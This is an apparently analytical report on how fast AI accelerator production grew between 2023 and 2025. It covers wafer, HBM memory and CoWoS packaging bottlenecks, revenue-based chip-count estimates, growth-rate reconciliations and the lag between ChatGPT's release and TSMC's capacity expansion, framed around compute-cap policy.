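# How fast AI chip supply grew during the demand shock of 2023 to 2025

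## What goes into an AI chip, and what happened to demand in 2023?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor package built for training and running AI models. Well-known examples are Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, and Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Nvidia and Google design these chips but outsource the manufacturing. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply most of the memory inside the package. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, orders for AI chips rose far faster than these suppliers had planned for. The expansion that followed, up to the end of 2025, provides rare evidence of how fast AI chip production can grow when buyers will take almost everything on offer.

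That record matters for proposals for a compute cap, an agreed limit on the computing power used for AI or on making or holding AI chips. If an international cap collapsed, how quickly factories could expand again would determine how much time governments had to react before the world's stock of chips far exceeded the old limit. A cap would go further than the compute thresholds that several governments already use. Those thresholds attach requirements to models trained above a given amount of computing power, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware.

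### From wafer to finished package

The computing die at the centre of an H100 is a rectangle of silicon that does the arithmetic. *AI Capacity Constraints*, a mid-2023 study by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives its area as 814 square millimetres. Nvidia says its Hopper design, which the H100 uses, has over 80 billion transistors. TSMC makes the die on a process called 4N, part of its 5-nanometre generation. The nanometre figure is a label for the generation and no longer measures any one part of the chip. A leading-edge wafer is a silicon disc 300 mm across that a factory has processed at the 5, 3 or 2 nm generation.

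IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from a policy think tank, describes how a factory, or fab, processes such a wafer. The fab coats the disc with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. It repeats this layer by layer, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring above them, over hundreds of steps. Machines treat the whole wafer at once, making as many dies as fit on it. A standard approximation of that number, for dies of area *A* on a disc of diameter *d*, is π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*), which gives about 63 for the H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the usual share of working dies at advanced generations between 50 and 85 percent, with large dies faring worse, so one wafer would give between 32 and 54 usable H100 dies.

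Six sites for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) surround the computing die. An HBM stack of the H100's generation consists of eight memory dies on top of a ninth die that controls them. SemiAnalysis reports that the stack's connection to the processor is 1,024 bits wide, compared with 64 bits for a module of DDR5, the ordinary memory of servers and PCs. According to Hsu (2025), of the market-research firm TrendForce, the memory maker starts a stack by etching vertical holes through the silicon, filling them with copper, and adding wiring and solder bumps. It then glues the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds the back thin, and adds bumps there too. Finally, it removes the carrier, stacks the dies and moulds them together. Wu (2024), in *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, also for TrendForce, estimates that an HBM die is 35 to 45 percent larger in area than a DDR5 die of the same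 capacity, and that the share of usable product is 20 to 30 percent lower.

Most versions of the H100 have working memory stacks in only five of the six sites. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes, giving the chip 80 gigabytes in total. A blank piece of silicon can fill the sixth site to keep the package stiff. SemiAnalysis found in mid-2023 that SK Hynix had over 95 percent of the market for HBM3, the version that most H100s need, although any of the three memory makers could in principle supply the stacks.

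TSMC then joins the computing die and the memory stacks using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring, and mounts the interposer on a substrate that carries the contacts to the circuit board. The H100's interposer is silicon, cut from a 300 mm wafer. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. This is why practically every advanced AI chip of the period went through the same packaging lines. Finally, the package goes through a functional test and "burn-in", a period at extreme temperatures and voltages. If a package fails in assembly, its computing die and memory are scrapped with it.

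### How long the steps take

No manufacturer publishes a production schedule for the H100, so the table combines outside estimates. The estimates from ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, cover chips in general rather than TSMC's 4N process.

| Interval | Length | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cycle of a chip, industry-wide | 12 weeks on average, upwards of 6 months for complex ones | ECIA |
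| HBM, from wafer start to final packaging | over two quarters | Wu |
| Test and dicing of the finished logic wafer | 1 to 4 weeks | Epoch AI |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and test | about 8 weeks | Epoch AI |
| From finished logic wafer to sale of the chip | 10 weeks (range 8 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| From entry into the CoWoS line to sale | 8 weeks (range 6 to 10) | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI counts the 8 to 14 weeks from when the computing die's wafer is complete, so the figure excludes the months the wafer spends in TSMC's fab. The 10 weeks and the 8 weeks don't add up to 18, because both intervals end at the sale and mostly overlap.

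The computing die and the memory are made at the same time, in different companies' factories. Packaging requires both, and final testing follows packaging. The minimum time from order to finished chip is therefore the time needed for the slower of the two parts, plus packaging and testing. Memory is probably slower, at 26 weeks or more, and the work at TSMC then takes about 8 weeks, for a total of about eight months. (If Wu's "final packaging" already includes the CoWoS stage, the total is a little over six months.) Even a supplier with idle machines would need half a year or more to fill a new order, unless it already had some of the parts in stock. Some parts were in stock in 2023. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia ordered computing wafers well before it could use them, and TSMC kept them almost finished in what the industry calls a die bank.

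### Why output equals the smallest supply

A computing die without memory is not a slower AI chip. It is not a product at all, and the same goes for memory stacks without a die or for an empty packaging line. Production, in Epoch AI's phrase, "scales only as fast as the slowest link". Written out, the number of finished chips per month is

*N* = *y* × min( *L* × *g*, *C* × *p*, *H* / *s* )

where *L* is the number of computing wafers that AI chip designers can obtain in the month and *g* the good dies per wafer; *C* is the number of packaging wafers and *p* the packages on each; *H* is the number of memory stacks and *s* the stacks each chip needs; and *y* is the share of packages that survive assembly.

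Suppose, with invented round numbers, that 4,000 computing wafers arrive in a month with 50 good dies each, enough for 200,000 chips. The packaging lines can process 5,000 wafers with 30 packages each, enough for 150,000 chips. The memory makers deliver 900,000 stacks, enough for 180,000 chips at five stacks per chip. If 98 percent of packages survive, the month's output is 147,000 chips. Packaging is the bottleneck, the stage that limits the number of finished chips. Doubling the supply of computing wafers would only enlarge the die bank. Raising packaging capacity by half, to 225,000, would increase output by only a fifth, because there is only enough memory for 180,000 chips.

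The rule can fail for a single month, because a manufacturer can draw on stored dies or memory. Over a year or more these reserves run out, and the rule holds well enough to organise the evidence. The growth rate of one stage is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to the growth of finished chips. The stage in short supply also changed between 2023 and 2025.

### Units and growth rates

Capacity is what the installed lines could make in a given period, and output is what they did make. Sales come later, and Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* generally counts a chip as sold once it is delivered and ready for installation, whether or not a data centre has switched it on. The gap between output and sales can be large. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, which count as output but not yet as sales.

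The industry states capacity in wafers per month, which for CoWoS means packaging wafers. Fewer packages fit on a wafer when the interposer is larger, so if a new chip needs an interposer twice the size, the same line produces about half as many chips. Most published figures give capacity at year-end. A line that grows evenly from 10,000 to 20,000 wafers per month over a year processes about 180,000 wafers that year, not the 240,000 found by multiplying the December figure by 12.

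Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. For example, one million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak speeds come from chip specifications, and performance on real workloads can differ. Computing power measured this way can grow much faster than the number of chips or wafers, because each new generation of chips is faster.

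The ramp rate is the factor by which capacity or output grows in a year. If a quantity grows from *a* to *b* in *m* months, its ramp rate is (*b*/*a*) raised to the power 12/*m*. For example, a quantity that doubles every nine months has a ramp rate of about 2.5.

The growth rate of annual chip production (a flow) differs from the growth rate of the total number of chips in existence (a stock). The stock at the end of a year is last year's stock plus this year's production, so its growth factor is one plus the ratio of new chips to old ones. For example, an industry might make one unit a year for five years, then increase production sixfold in the sixth year and by a factor of 2.5 in the seventh, and hold it level after that.

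| Year | Flow | Growth of flow | Stock | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 5 | – |
| 1 | 6 | 6.0× | 11 | 2.2× |
| 2 | 15 | 2.5× | 26 | 2.4× |
| 3 | 15 | 1.0× | 41 | 1.6× |

In year 2, growth in the flow falls by more than half while growth in the stock rises slightly. In year 3, the stock still grows 60 percent even though production has stopped growing. The two growth factors are based on Epoch AI's estimates that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Flow and stock grow equally fast only when the flow has grown at a steady rate for a long time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, but this figure is a running total of sales that doesn't deduct retired chips. The difference between flow and stock matters for a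 compute cap because a limit on making chips restrains the flow but leaves the existing stock in use, while a limit on holding chips restrains the stock.

### The shock of 2023

In the quarter that ended in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Nvidia had total revenue of $6.05 billion, 21 percent less than a year before. In the quarter that ended in January 2024, Nvidia (2024) reported $22.1 billion, of which $18.4 billion came from data centres. Data-centre revenue had grown by 409 percent, from about $3.6 billion. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* attributes the increase to shipments of Hopper chips for language models, recommendation engines and generative AI, along with networking equipment. Revenue understates the rise in demand because it counts only what Nvidia managed to deliver, and in mid-2023 SemiAnalysis expected the H100 to remain sold out until early 2024. Some of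 the orders were speculative, though. SemiAnalysis also described buyers who were unsure whether their projects had a market, and Chinese firms that were stocking up before American export controls tightened.

The episode resembles a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition and researchers can watch how people or firms respond. It is normally hard to tell whether an industry grew because customers wanted more or because production had become cheaper or easier. Here the change began with customers, and suppliers were not recovering from a shortage. Nvidia's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) describes a supply chain that in 2022 "swung from severe shortage to excess", and SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC's 5 nm lines were running below 70 percent of capacity in mid-2023 because sales of phones and PCs were weak. The suppliers' next steps were therefore largely a response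 to demand. The resemblance is incomplete because the H100 was also new in these months and some customers would have bought a faster chip without ChatGPT, so part of the fivefold rise came from an ordinary change of product generation. There is also no second chip industry, untouched by the boom, to compare with the first.

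## How fast did the total supply of AI computing power grow?

According to Epoch AI, newly sold computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. These figures include the gains from faster chips, so they overstate how quickly production expanded, by an amount that varied a great deal from year to year. Epoch AI has also published growth factors of 3.3 and 2.7, which differ from these mostly because they cover different periods.

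### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia reports its quarterly revenue from computing products but not how many chips it ships, so Epoch AI estimates shipments from revenue. It subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. Nvidia's compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after.

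As a rough calculation for the middle year, if 97 percent of the $38.9 billion came from hardware, and the H100 brought in 80 percent of that, H100 revenue was about $30 billion. Epoch AI assumes an average price of $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, which gives between 860,000 and 1.1 million chips. Epoch AI's actual model works quarter by quarter. For the last quarter of 2023, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 422,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 356,000 to 501,000.

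Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. The model's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. They are slightly high for Hopper and about 15 percent low for Blackwell, possibly because the model assigns some revenue to the wrong generation or assumes too high a price for Blackwell chips.

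Estimating Google's TPU supply takes more inference. Google buys TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, whose revenue from AI semiconductors was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Broadcom's management has said that 65 to 70 percent of this revenue comes from custom chips. Epoch AI subtracts the roughly $1 billion that Meta reported spending with Broadcom and attributes the remaining $7 billion to $7.5 billion to Google. It then estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin to get a price, about $2,700 for the small TPU v5e. Epoch AI runs this calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and reports the median and the middle 90 percent of the results.

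The estimates for AMD, like those for Nvidia, start from revenue, and those for Huawei combine counts by outside analysts. The estimates for Amazon were the least reliable. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, Amazon's main AI chip, but Amazon disclosed a month later that it had 1.4 million.

The last step converts chips into H100-equivalents according to their peak 8-bit speed. Nvidia's older A100 counts as 0.32, a TPU v5e as 0.20 and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, as 2.5. The estimated growth rate depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of its research, cites a November 2026 analysis in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The agent measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

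If Epoch AI's prices are too high by the same fraction every year, its counts are too low but its growth rates are still correct. Errors that change over time, such as an undercount of only Blackwell chips, distort the growth rates too.

### Reconciling the growth rates

The 2.7 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which also estimates growth in the total stock of AI computing power. All figures below measure computing power in H100-equivalents.

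| Growth | What grew | Flow or stock | Period | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 6× | Computing power sold per quarter | Flow | 2023 | October 2026 |
| about 2.5× a year | Computing power sold per quarter | Flow | Since 2024 | October 2026 |
| 3.3× a year | Computing power sold per quarter, one trend line | Flow | Since 2022 | January 2026 |
| 2.7× | Computing power added per year | Flow | 2025 against 2024 | May 2026 |
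| about 3× | All computing power sold to date | Stock | End of 2024 to end of 2025 | May 2026 |

Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 is the annual growth factor of computing capacity sold per quarter, although Epoch AI presented it as growth in "total available computing capacity", which would also include chips sold in earlier quarters. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales, and the slope corresponds to a factor of 3.3 a year, or a doubling every seven months.

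That line averages the surge of 2023 and the slower growth afterwards. For example, sales that grow sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two grow by an average of about 3.3 times a year (the cube root of 6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5). The slowdown was already visible in the January data, where Nvidia's quarterly sales of computing power grew 5.8-fold between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, and then 2.6-fold a year until the third quarter of 2025.

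The 90 percent interval around the 3.3 estimate, from 2.7 to 4.1, therefore gives little guidance on any particular year. It reflects the scatter of the quarterly points around the line, leaves out the uncertainty in the chip counts, and assumes a single rate throughout. The later estimate of 2.5 for the years since 2024 falls outside the interval.

The data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, which may also distort the trend. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal and puts the three companies' share of production at the start of 2024 at under 10 percent. But its own table implies that they accounted for about 25 percent of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024, and adding that much at once would make the trend line artificially steep. The conclusion still holds, because a line fitted to Nvidia's sales alone, from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of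 2025, also gives 3.3.

The two figures from May 2026 are also consistent with each other. If the stock tripled to about 20 million H100-equivalents during 2025, it grew by 13.3 million from 6.7 million. Annual additions grew 2.7-fold that year, which implies 4.9 million were added in 2024 and 1.8 million in all earlier years. That is close to the roughly 1.6 million in the January data for 2022 and 2023, which omit three companies whose coverage starts later. The stock grew faster than annual additions because so few chips existed before the surge.

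Not all of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it said installation took weeks. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if the whole industry took one quarter to install its chips, and about 12 million if it took two. In an older estimate, Epoch AI found that the total stock of computing power from Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019.

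### More chips or more power per chip

This comparison covers only Nvidia and Google because no other company has estimates for all of 2023, 2024 and 2025. This also avoids the Trainium2 figures that Epoch AI later cut. The totals below add up the quarterly medians in the January 2026 data, which are incomplete for the last quarter of 2025.

| Period | Chips sold (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | H100-equivalents per chip |
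|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.31 | 1.29 | 0.56 |
| 2024 | 6.02 | 4.05 | 0.67 |
| January–September 2024 | 4.21 | 2.53 | 0.60 |
| January–September 2025 | 5.35 | 7.83 | 1.46 |

In 2024, the total computing power of the chips the two companies sold grew by a factor of 3.1, mostly because they made more chips. They sold 6.02 million chips, 2.6 times as many as in 2023, and the average chip's computing power rose from 0.56 to 0.67 of an H100's, a factor of 1.2 (2.6 × 1.2 = 3.1).

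In the first nine months of 2025, AI computing power again grew 3.1-fold over a year earlier, but this time mostly because the chips were more powerful. The number of chips rose only 27 percent, while the computing power of the average chip rose 2.4-fold. If Epoch AI has undercounted Blackwell by as much as Huang's figure suggests, the number of chips rose by closer to 40 percent.

Nvidia's package sales understate how much factories expanded in 2025, because a Blackwell package contains two computing dies and an H100 has one. Nvidia sold 2.63 million packages in the first nine months of 2024 and 3.28 million in the same months of 2025, a rise of 25 percent. The number of dies in those packages doubled, from 2.63 million to 5.34 million. Computing power grew 2.9-fold, so the average die delivered about 1.4 times as much as before. Some of that increase came from selling fewer H20s rather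 than from faster silicon. The H20 is a version of the Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules for China, and it counts as only 0.15 of an H100.

Memory per chip rose too. Epoch AI notes that the B300, a later Blackwell chip, has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200, the last major Hopper model. The number of packages therefore understates how much factories had to supply in 2025, and the number of H100-equivalents overstates it. The doubling in dies is the best measure of growth in Nvidia's computing silicon.

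Package counts also mix large chips with small ones. Google's TPUs made up 44 percent of the chips in the 2023 total but only 15 percent of the computing power, because most of them were the small v5e.

### What the chips cost to make

Another measure of growth is what chip designers spend on parts. Epoch AI estimates this by multiplying the number of chips produced by the estimated cost of each chip's computing dies, memory, packaging and other components. By this estimate, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent about $22 billion in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, or 2.4 times as much. (Epoch AI's explorer for these estimates, *AI Chip Components*, gives roughly $53 billion for 2025.) High-bandwidth memory accounted for around $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

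The figures cover only the chips, not servers, networking, buildings or power supply. They also track production more closely than sales figures do. Epoch AI assigns parts to the quarter in which a manufacturer probably used them, not the quarter of the sale, and includes chips that Nvidia and AMD had built but not yet sold.

The spending figure of 2.4 is much closer to the doubling in Nvidia's dies than to the 25 percent rise in its packages. The money went largely on chips that each contained more silicon and memory. The figure doesn't measure physical expansion, because spending rises with prices even if factories make nothing extra. It also isn't an independent check, because it starts from the same sales estimates.

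### Why growth slowed after 2023

Growth may have fallen from sixfold to 2.5-fold because suppliers reached a limit, because the same additions were smaller relative to a larger base, or because a new generation of chips had boosted growth in 2023. Nvidia's quarterly figures help to distinguish between these explanations, but single quarters are approximate because Epoch AI spreads sales evenly within Nvidia's fiscal quarters to fit them to the calendar.

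| Nvidia sales | Chips (thousands) | H100-equivalents (thousands) | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 174 | 77 | 0.44 |
| Q4 2023 | 466 | 450 | 0.96 |
| Q4 2024 | 1,208 | 1,238 | 1.03 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,032 | 2,373 | 2.30 |

The number of chips grew at nearly the same rate in both years, 2.7-fold over 2023 and 2.6-fold over 2024, but computing power per chip grew 2.2-fold in 2023 and less than 1.1-fold in 2024. During 2023 Nvidia replaced the A100 with the H100, which is about three times as fast. No comparable change came in 2024 until the last quarter, when the first 200,000 or so B200s arrived, and the slow H20s held the average down. The gap between chip generations therefore explains nearly all of the slowdown between 2023 and 2024, at least for Nvidia.

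Chip production may even have accelerated in 2024, because growth in 2023 started from an unusually low base. Nvidia sold about 226,000 chips in the second quarter of 2022 but only 174,000 in the fourth. From the second quarter of 2022 to the end of 2023, sales only doubled, a ramp rate of about 1.6. Part of the rise in 2023 was therefore a recovery, which suppliers could meet partly with idle capacity.

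A larger base lowers the growth factor, because an industry that adds the same amount every year grows by a smaller percentage each time. But this cannot fully explain the lower growth factor, because Nvidia's additions were increasing. Its quarterly sales rose by about 370,000 H100-equivalents during 2023, by 790,000 during 2024 and by 1.1 million in the first three quarters of 2025.

It is harder to tell from sales whether supply limited growth. According to Epoch AI, leading-edge wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory have all been in tight supply since 2023. Production, rather than demand, therefore probably limited growth in 2024 and 2025. But supply was also tight during the sixfold growth of 2023, so the existence of a shortage can't by itself explain why growth slowed.

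Excluding the chips that Nvidia made specially for China, the number of Nvidia dies sold per quarter grew steadily, by a factor of 2.5 in the year to the last quarter of 2024 and 2.4 in the year to the third quarter of 2025. With those chips included, growth slowed from 3-fold to 1.8-fold. Much of that slowdown came from the American government blocking H20 sales to China in April 2025, rather than from a tighter limit on supply. The steady growth doesn't prove that wafer fabs grew at the same rate, since Nvidia could take over capacity from makers of phones and PCs.

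Spending figures also don't show what limited the growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's AI sales grew about 70 percent a year after the 2023 jump, and that chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Together these imply that computing power grew about 2.2-fold a year, not far below the measured rate. Buyers may have had budgets that grew 70 percent a year, or they may have spent only as much as the available chips allowed.

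Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect another lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of July 2026.

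## How long did supply take to respond to ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four and a half months later, a customer asked TSMC for much more CoWoS packaging. Chips packaged on newly ordered machines probably first reached buyers at the end of 2023 or in early 2024. But Nvidia's data-centre revenue had already more than doubled between the spring and summer of 2023. Most of the parts in the chips it sold that summer must already have been in production or in stock, and TSMC's 5 nm lines had spare capacity.

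### From ChatGPT's release to TSMC's expansion

The earliest dated request for more packaging appears in TSMC's *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held on 20 April. When an analyst asked about packaging capacity, Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, replied that packaging revenue would be lower in 2023 than in 2022 because customer demand was weak. C. C. Wei, the chief executive, then said that an unnamed customer had phoned "in these 2 days" to request a big increase, especially in CoWoS, and that TSMC was still evaluating the request. Earlier in the call, Wei had said it was too soon to put a number on AI's contribution to TSMC's business.

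On 24 May, Nvidia forecast total revenue of about $11.0 billion for the quarter ending in late July, up from $7.2 billion in the previous quarter. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company had secured substantially more supply for the second half of the year. Revenue for the July quarter was $13.5 billion.

The Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes reported that TSMC had promised Nvidia 10,000 extra CoWoS wafers during 2023, according to the Dutch technology site Tweakers. Spread over six months, that would be about 1,700 a month, or a fifth of the 8,000 a month that DigiTimes gave as TSMC's capacity in June.

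In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held on 20 July, Wei said TSMC had no problem supplying the computing wafers but could hardly meet all the demand for CoWoS. He expected the shortage to ease "probably towards the end of next year". He was imprecise about how much CoWoS capacity would grow, and TSMC corrected his answer after the call, saying it would double in 2024 compared with 2023.

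On 6 September TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage on a sudden threefold increase in demand for CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). He also told the newspaper Nikkei that TSMC was trying to meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC*, which reported the interview, the shortage was expected to last around 18 months, until about March 2025.

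Liu's two figures are hard to reconcile. If demand had tripled and TSMC was meeting 80 percent of it, output would have been 2.4 times its earlier level, far more than the reported capacity additions would allow. Both figures could be right if many CoWoS lines had been idle before the surge, or if the threefold increase referred to orders for later delivery.

On TSMC's earnings call of 18 January 2024, Wei again pushed back the expected end of the shortage, saying it would probably continue into 2025. He said TSMC was doubling its output in 2024 but that this was "still not enough" (Insider Monkey, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*).

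### The three delays in months

The delay from signal to order was about four and a half months, if the signal was ChatGPT's release and the order was the April phone call that Wei described. Chip designers had probably begun ordering more before that call. SemiAnalysis found that AI demand had absorbed all the slack in CoWoS and high-bandwidth memory by the first quarter of 2023, so the orders that filled the existing lines came within about four months of the release. The April call was a request for capacity that did not yet exist, and TSMC took up to three more months to announce an expansion.

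Existing lines can deliver extra output about two months after an order if all the parts are in stock, and after about eight months if the memory has yet to be made. Suppliers can also modify existing lines to process more wafers. Zafar's *TSMC Boosts AI Packaging Capacity To 15,000 Wafers Per Month Says Report* relayed Taiwanese reports in late 2023 that TSMC had done this, roughly half a year or more after the phone call.

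New packaging lines need specialised tools, which suppliers took three to six months to deliver, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*, which cites DigiTimes. Packaging and testing the chips adds two months, for a total of five to eight months from ordering the tools to finished chips, not counting the time needed to install the tools and check that they work. Tools ordered on the day of TSMC's April call would therefore have produced their first finished chips between late September and late December 2023 at the earliest. Even a short installation period would have pushed most of the new output into 2024, the year in which TSMC said it would double production.

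That calculation assumes a suitable building is already available. TSMC opened a large packaging plant at Zhunan in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, so it must have started the project before the release. Tom's Hardware reported that the plant was at first ready only for SoIC, a different method that stacks dies directly on one another.

| Delay | Estimated length | Main evidence |
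|---|---|---|
| From ChatGPT's release to a request for new packaging capacity | about 4.5 months | Wei's account of the phone call |
| From order to extra chips from existing lines | about 2 months with parts in stock, about 8 without | Production times |
| From order to first chips from new lines | 5 to 8 months, plus installation | Tool delivery and production times |
| From the April request to the expected end of the shortage | 20 to 23 months | Forecasts by Wei and Liu in 2023 |

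The fourth row shows a much longer time than the others because new lines relieve a shortage only when their combined output catches up with demand, and demand was still rising. The second and third rows show how soon extra chips can appear, while the fourth shows how soon buyers can get all the chips they want.

### Nvidia's sales and customers' waiting times

The table shows Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue for each fiscal quarter. This revenue includes networking equipment as well as chips. The quarters add up to $47.5 billion for the year to January 2024 and $115.3 billion for the next year, matching the annual totals in Epoch AI's data.

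| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue ($ billion) | Increase on previous quarter ($ billion) | Events during the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 3.6 | – | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | 4.3 | 0.7 | Customer asks TSMC for much more CoWoS |
| July 2023 | 10.3 | 6.0 | Nvidia's May forecast; TSMC announces expansion |
| October 2023 | 14.5 | 4.2 | Liu expects about 18 more months of shortage |
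| January 2024 | 18.4 | 3.9 | Wei expects shortage to last into 2025 |
| April 2024 | 22.6 | 4.2 | H100 waiting times fall |
| July 2024 | 26.3 | 3.7 | – |
| October 2024 | 30.8 | 4.5 | – |
| January 2025 | 35.6 | 4.8 | Blackwell brings in about $11 billion |

The largest increase, $6.0 billion, came between May and July 2023. A packaging machine ordered after the April phone call would have arrived in late July at the earliest, too late to contribute. Over the next six quarters, revenue rose by between $3.7 billion and $4.8 billion each quarter. Suppliers that add capacity in roughly equal steps would produce this pattern, but changes in the mix of chips and in networking sales also affect revenue.

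Customers' waits for the H100 shortened about a year before the date Liu had given for the end of the shortage. In mid-2023, SemiAnalysis forecast that the H100 would stay sold out until early 2024, which implies a wait of half a year or more for a new buyer. UBS analysts estimated in February 2024 that the wait had fallen to three or four months, from eight to eleven months in late 2023. Growing output, withdrawn speculative orders or both could have shortened the wait, and waiting times alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed. Waits can also fall while a shortage persists, because large customers with long-term contracts may still want more chips than they receive.

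### Where the additional chips came from

For the chips that Nvidia sold between May and July 2023, memory makers started the memory between September and November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, if making an AI chip takes eight months from the start of its memory. If it takes a little over six months, they started between late October and late January. TSMC had to start the computing wafers between about December and February, assuming three months in the fab and ten weeks from finished wafer to sale.

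The July quarter therefore drew heavily on production that companies had planned for the H100's launch, or on parts left over from the weak sales of 2022. Nvidia had begun shipping the H100 by October 2022. ChatGPT ensured that customers would buy the chips immediately and at full price, but it came too late to have caused much of the production of the memory they used. The computing dies that Nvidia had stockpiled could support sales later in 2023, but only as fast as the supply of packaging and memory allowed.

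**Idle 5 nm lines.** The downturn in phones and PCs hurt TSMC as a whole. Its *Quarterly Management Report* (2024) puts shipments at 12.0 million wafers in 2023, down 21 percent from 15.3 million in 2022. TSMC (2023) also reported that its third-quarter revenue was 14.6 percent lower in dollars than a year earlier, even though AI orders were rising.

AI chips used few wafers compared with this fall in shipments. Nvidia sold roughly 422,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2023, which required between 8,000 and 13,000 computing wafers at 32 to 54 working dies per wafer. That is less than 2 percent of the 745,000-wafer drop in TSMC's shipments from the same quarter of 2022. Most of the missing wafers belonged to older generations that could not produce an H100, so the comparison shows only the difference in scale. SemiAnalysis's estimate that 5 nm lines were less than 70 percent full and Wei's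 July statement about computing wafers are more direct evidence.

The spare capacity was already shrinking by autumn 2023. The 5 nm generation rose from 30 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter to 37 percent in the third, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 2023 Third Quarter Earnings Call Excerpts* (2023). Total revenue also rose, so if wafers made up the same share of it in both quarters, 5 nm revenue increased by about 36 percent. Much of this increase probably came from phone chips, since TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 33 percent in the same quarter, but it still shows how much more the existing 5 nm lines could produce at short notice.

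Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 5.1-fold in the year to January 2024, while the number of AI chips it sold grew only 2.7-fold between the last calendar quarters of 2022 and 2023. Revenue per chip, including networking revenue, therefore rose about 1.9-fold. Much of that rise came from replacing the A100, which Epoch AI prices at $10,000 to $15,000, with the H100, at $27,000 to $35,000. TSMC packages both chips on its CoWoS lines, so Nvidia could earn more than twice as much from the same packaging capacity by using it for H100s instead of A100s.

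This switch cannot explain the whole jump between April and July 2023, because Nvidia was already earning much more from the H100 than from the A100 by January. The number of chips must have risen sharply too.

There is less evidence that Nvidia raised the price of the H100 itself. Epoch AI uses the same price range for 2022 and 2023 and a slightly lower one for 2024, but it is less certain about 2023 because of the shortage. Resellers may have taken some of the profit from the shortage. One report in Epoch AI's data gives street prices of $35,000 to $69,000 for the H800, a version of the H100 for China, although Epoch AI considers the upper end unrepresentative.

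Taking CoWoS packaging capacity from other products could have increased AI chip supply only to a limited extent. Nvidia and AMD already used 70 to 80 percent of that capacity in June 2023, according to Tom's Hardware, and Broadcom used about 10 percent. About twenty smaller chip designers shared the remaining 10 to 20 percent. If Nvidia and AMD had taken all of that remainder, their own supply would have risen by 13 to 29 percent. Taking Broadcom's share as well would have added little to the total supply of AI chips, because Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs, which are also AI chips.

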